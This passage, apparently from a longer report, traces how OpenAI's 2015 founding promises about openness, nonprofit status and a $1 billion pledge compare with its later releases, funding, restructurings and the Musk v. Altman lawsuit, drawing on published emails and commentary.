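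Sutskever did not dispute this or say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

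This was only three weeks after the launch. Sutskever's reply is a reasonable answer to Alexander, but it abandons much of what Altman had told Levy. If OpenAI withholds the science of the most powerful systems, the many AIs that were supposed to restrain a bad actor will be weaker than OpenAI's own. People would have to trust OpenAI with the advantage that Altman had not wanted any single organisation to have.

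The founders shared this view outside OpenAI to some extent. In a March 2016 draft for Wired, Brockman warned that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. On an early mission page, OpenAI told readers to expect "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns" and promised not to keep information private "for private benefit".

Years later, the Hacker News user Jensson called OpenAI's account of its mission a "hidden agenda" and said OpenAI had "completely betrayed" the launch announcement. "Hidden" is too strong, given the mission page, although few readers of the Levy interview would have guessed the agenda. OpenAI clearly broke the promise Altman made in that interview, but the announcement itself had only encouraged researchers to publish.

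### What OpenAI released, and why

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but at first released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The mission page had described this kind of caution. The fear looks exaggerated in hindsight, but an unnecessary delay does little harm, whereas a released model can't be taken back if people misuse it.

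In October 2022, Altman gave OpenAI's board a very different reason for releasing a model. In an email that Willison reproduces from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Altman proposed a model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it before Stability, a company known for its open image generator, or anyone else released one like it. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

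In 2015 Altman had wanted many AIs so that nobody would have too much power, but in this passage he wanted to give one away so that there would be fewer competitors. Someone who shared Alexander's fears might approve, since fewer new developers could mean fewer careless ones. But Altman did not give that reason there, and making it harder for rivals to raise money is very close to the "private benefit" that OpenAI had once ruled out. OpenAI did not publish another open language model for almost three years.

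OpenAI defended its record in March 2024, after Musk sued. It quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had known the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (AI that can do most things people can). The quotation stopped just before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI also argued that it was sharing AI by other means, because hundreds of millions of people used its free version every day.

Free access does spread many of the benefits, and it is safer than open models in one way, because the company can watch for misuse and block malicious users. But the company can also block anyone else, and it controls how much AI its users have. They therefore could not act as a check on OpenAI in the way Altman had described to Levy.

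Asked on Reddit in early 2025 about releasing trained models, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", according to Willison. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the issue was not the highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models that anyone could download, run and modify, but not its most capable ones. Before the release, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it would add little to what other open models could already do.

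## The nonprofit, the $1 billion and the founders' motives

OpenAI's founders also promised not to let money determine the laboratory's direction. They wrote in the announcement that, as a nonprofit, OpenAI would aim "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". A nonprofit can sell things, pay high salaries and own ordinary companies, but it has no shareholders and cannot pay out profits to owners. Its directors therefore have no investors to answer to if they decide a profitable product is too dangerous to sell.

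This removes only one source of pressure. Donors can still want influence, employees can still want to get rich, and a founder may care more about beating Google than about money. Readers in 2015 had to guess at those motives from a one-page announcement. Many of their guesses can now be checked against drafts and emails that came out later.

### How $100 million became $1 billion

A laboratory cannot spend a pledge until the donor pays, and donors can change their minds or fall out with the recipients. Some journalists did not distinguish between pledges and money already given. Two days after the launch, SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) described OpenAI as starting out "with $1 billion in donations".

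In an undated draft of the announcement, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, the founders put the commitments at "more than $100M". The draft's nine donors are practically the same as those in the published list, so the total rose about tenfold, to $1 billion, without a new donor.

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but in November 2015 Musk told them by email that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and offered to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". The founders therefore chose the figure partly for how it would sound, though Musk was rich enough to cover any shortfall himself.

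Most of the money never came. OpenAI reported that by March 2024 the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total, about $135 million, was roughly a seventh of the announced $1 billion and much closer to what Altman and Brockman had planned. The founders had warned that they would spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the first few years, so slow payments alone would not have broken a promise. But Musk withheld his funding during a quarrel in 2017, and Hoffman had to cover salaries and operations. Once OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, donors had much less reason to pay the rest.

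OpenAI published Musk's email about the $1 billion after he sued the company, and Musk has cited other private documents against OpenAI. Each side had a reason to leave out whatever hurt its case, so the most trustworthy passages are those that embarrass the side that released them.

### An advertisement for researchers

Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the site Stratechery, argued within days that the announcement could be read as a recruiting advertisement. He focused on one line rather than the language about helping humanity: "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." Higginbotham (2015) reported his argument for Fortune in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*.

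Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu were hiring many of the best machine-learning researchers, and they could offer them enormous datasets. Higginbotham thought OpenAI's nonprofit status and openness were meant to attract the same people. Openness did matter to researchers, and Apple reportedly had trouble hiring experts partly because it didn't want to share its results. But Facebook already published its research fairly quickly, so OpenAI's nonprofit status was more unusual than its openness.

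Thompson was right, and Musk had made the point more strongly in a private email to Altman on 8 December. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote, adding that he was not sure Brockman "totally gets that". Altman replied with a draft in which he conceded that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" just before the line about the best in the field. With that wording, the founders were clearly addressing researchers who had better-paid offers elsewhere. In the published version, "the work is difficult" replaced the remark about pay.

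The founders kept thinking this way after the launch. In a February 2016 email published by OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months, so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp" (pay). He also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and thought keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit.

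None of this shows that the founders were insincere. A laboratory needs good staff to do any good, and Altman had written publicly about human extinction months before the launch. A commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives* pointed out that Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom in 2015. In another discussion, a user who suspected Altman of social manoeuvring conceded that Altman's concern was probably genuine, though not necessarily his main reason for founding OpenAI. Still, a promise that helps with hiring becomes less useful once a laboratory can attract people with shares or famous products, and readers then need another reason to expect the founders to keep it.

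### Y Combinator, Tesla and Google

When OpenAI launched, Y Combinator's research arm, YC Research, appeared as one of nine donors. The founders had originally planned a much closer connection. In a draft of the announcement, the laboratory was called YC AI and was the first group inside YC Research, with Altman and Musk only as advisers. YC Research did not call the laboratory a nonprofit or mention financial returns in the draft, though both are in the opening lines of the final announcement. The draft also contained the phrase "existential risk", which the founders later dropped.

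By 20 November Altman was planning to set up YC AI as a nonprofit registered in Delaware. Musk replied that it should be independent and not sound like a subsidiary of Y Combinator. He also objected that "the YC stock along with a salary from the nonprofit" would muddy people's incentives. If he had understood the plan correctly, researchers at a charity would have profited when Y Combinator's startups did well, which would have given anyone who suspected a business interest a good argument. By the launch, the founders had at least given the laboratory its own name and presented it as a separate organisation.

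In the same email, Musk suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" instead. A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, but he had questioned the nonprofit structure himself three weeks before the launch, though he seems to have been worried mainly about incentives.

In 2015 the visible benefit was to OpenAI, since Altman expected Tesla to give its researchers data. A plan that would help Tesla appears only later. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever worried that if OpenAI bought the chip startup Cerebras, the purchase would go through Tesla, which had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns. Early in 2018 Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. He forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and commented that this was "exactly right". Under this plan, Tesla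 would pay for OpenAI's research, and OpenAI's expertise would speed up Tesla's work on self-driving cars. These emails do not show that Musk had such a plan when he helped to found OpenAI.

Rivalry with Google, by contrast, was a motive from the start. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by opponents of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes a 2015 email in which Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI".

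The announcement does not mention Google. But the founders' rivalry with Google is hard to separate from their concern about safety, because they feared what Google's laboratory, DeepMind, might do with the technology. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2017 that they shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

### Who would get rich?

Hacker News users have since accused OpenAI of choosing a nonprofit structure for personal gain. The comments below date from years after the launch, when users already knew about the for-profit company, so they were not predictions. One user complained that people could "use a favorable structure until it's time to enrich yourself". Another thought the nonprofit label meant nothing because a nonprofit can turn its profits into salaries. Others replied that nobody owns a nonprofit and that it must spend its resources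 on its mission. One noted that it is not unusual for a nonprofit to own a business, and gave Mozilla and the Girl Scouts as examples.

Some evidence from 2015 supports the suspicion about pay. In the email about Google, Altman wanted the technology to belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Startup employees who get rich usually do so through shares, which a nonprofit can't give them. Altman was therefore looking for a substitute from the beginning, and it may have been the Y Combinator stock that Musk disliked.

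Greed is a poor explanation for the donors' gifts, because giving to a nonprofit does not entitle anyone to a share of later profits. One commenter, who had been around people worried about AI risk in 2015, recalled that it was "kind of crazy" to expect any profit in AI then, and thought the donors probably never expected to get their money back.

Saving tax is not a much more convincing motive. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity, but the deduction normally saves them only part of what they gave. In reply to a complaint about lost tax revenue, a Hacker News user pointed out that companies pay tax on profits and that OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary had only made losses.

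Much better evidence of a financial motive dates from 2017. While negotiating over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return" in two or three years drive their decisions. They thought their own shares were good enough, so they had not pushed back over who would control the company. OpenAI itself published this admission, although it reflects poorly on the company. Anyone who believed in 2015 that the founders were indifferent to money would have been wrong about two of them within two years.

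### Why donations stopped being enough

OpenAI says it made the change because it needed more money for computing than it could raise from donors. The emails support this, because they show Sutskever changing his mind at the time. In February 2016 he told Musk that a lack of "key ideas", which came from top people, was holding AI back, and that large computer clusters were worth having but less important. If he was right, a charity with excellent researchers could compete with Google.

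By June 2017 Sutskever thought the economics had changed. A big cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but it could not make one large experiment run faster, so even a university could keep up. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors to run an experiment a hundred times bigger in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

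The immediate cost was still modest. In July he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. The $1 billion would have covered this many times over if the donors had paid it. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to rise exponentially each year, and he estimated that building AGI would take "less than $10B in hardware". Even the full pledge might have paid for only a tenth of that.

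That month Brockman proposed three stages to Musk: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for AI research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project, which he dated "??". Musk had just written that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to "change course". According to Brockman's notes from an earlier meeting, Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might no longer be.

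The founders wanted investors because they were short of money, but they fought about who should own and run the company, which the shortage did not settle.

### Musk's bid for control

In August 2017 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. According to OpenAI, he then demanded most of the shares, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive. His own email confirms the part about control. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his influence to fall quickly to about a quarter as the board grew.

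The evidence about the shares is a message from Shivon Zilis, a go-between, who reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent. OpenAI also claims that he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but its only evidence is its own recollection of a call. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the project. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

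Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also had doubts about Altman and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over. He said he would pay nothing more until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit, because otherwise he was a fool giving them "free funding" to create a startup. Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

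Both sides of the later lawsuit could cite this exchange. Musk made the nonprofit a condition of further donations, but only after he had failed to get the for-profit company he wanted. Altman's enthusiasm for the nonprofit did not last, since OpenAI announced a for-profit arm eighteen months later.

The founders looked for alternatives first. They considered an initial coin offering (a public sale of a new cryptocurrency), but Musk said it would make OpenAI lose its credibility. In January 2018 Brockman found that some people were willing to donate, but that there was a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk left in February. In December he told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

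### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In a reply to Musk drafted in 2022, OpenAI's leadership described this as the only way they had seen to raise the capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". The board could also cancel all the shares if safety required it. OpenAI offered Musk shares several times, and he declined. Before the 2019 announcement, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

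The nonprofit still existed, but its laboratory now had investors who expected a return, which the founders had promised to avoid. A Hacker News user later wrote that the nonprofit had transferred its code and data to the new company for about $60 million, a price set by an outside firm, and that this had grown into a stake worth about $200 billion. If those figures are right, the nonprofit became far richer than the 2015 donors could have made it. Its wealth also came to depend on the company's commercial success.

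OpenAI reorganised again in 2025. It dropped an earlier plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control, and in October the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation without the profit caps. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, critics argued during the planning that the changes would remove five of six important safeguards, including the caps and the clear priority of the mission over investors. In the letter discussed there, OpenAI conceded that the nonprofit's oversight had deterred investors, whereas in 2015 the founders had presented freedom from investors as the laboratory's main advantage.

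### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued over this shift away from the original nonprofit. OpenAI's main reply was that he had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it.

The two sides also fought over how to quote the evidence. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accused Musk of taking snippets of Brockman's private journal out of context. It also objected to a court filing that quoted a 2017 conversation in a way that made Musk appear to want OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic". The fuller record shows that he had discussed turning it into a "B-corp" or "C-corp". The complaint is fair, but OpenAI had been just as selective in quoting Sutskever's email about openness.

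A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). One Hacker News user stressed that the case failed because of the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, so the court never tested whether OpenAI had breached its charitable mission. On that account, the verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its 2015 promise.
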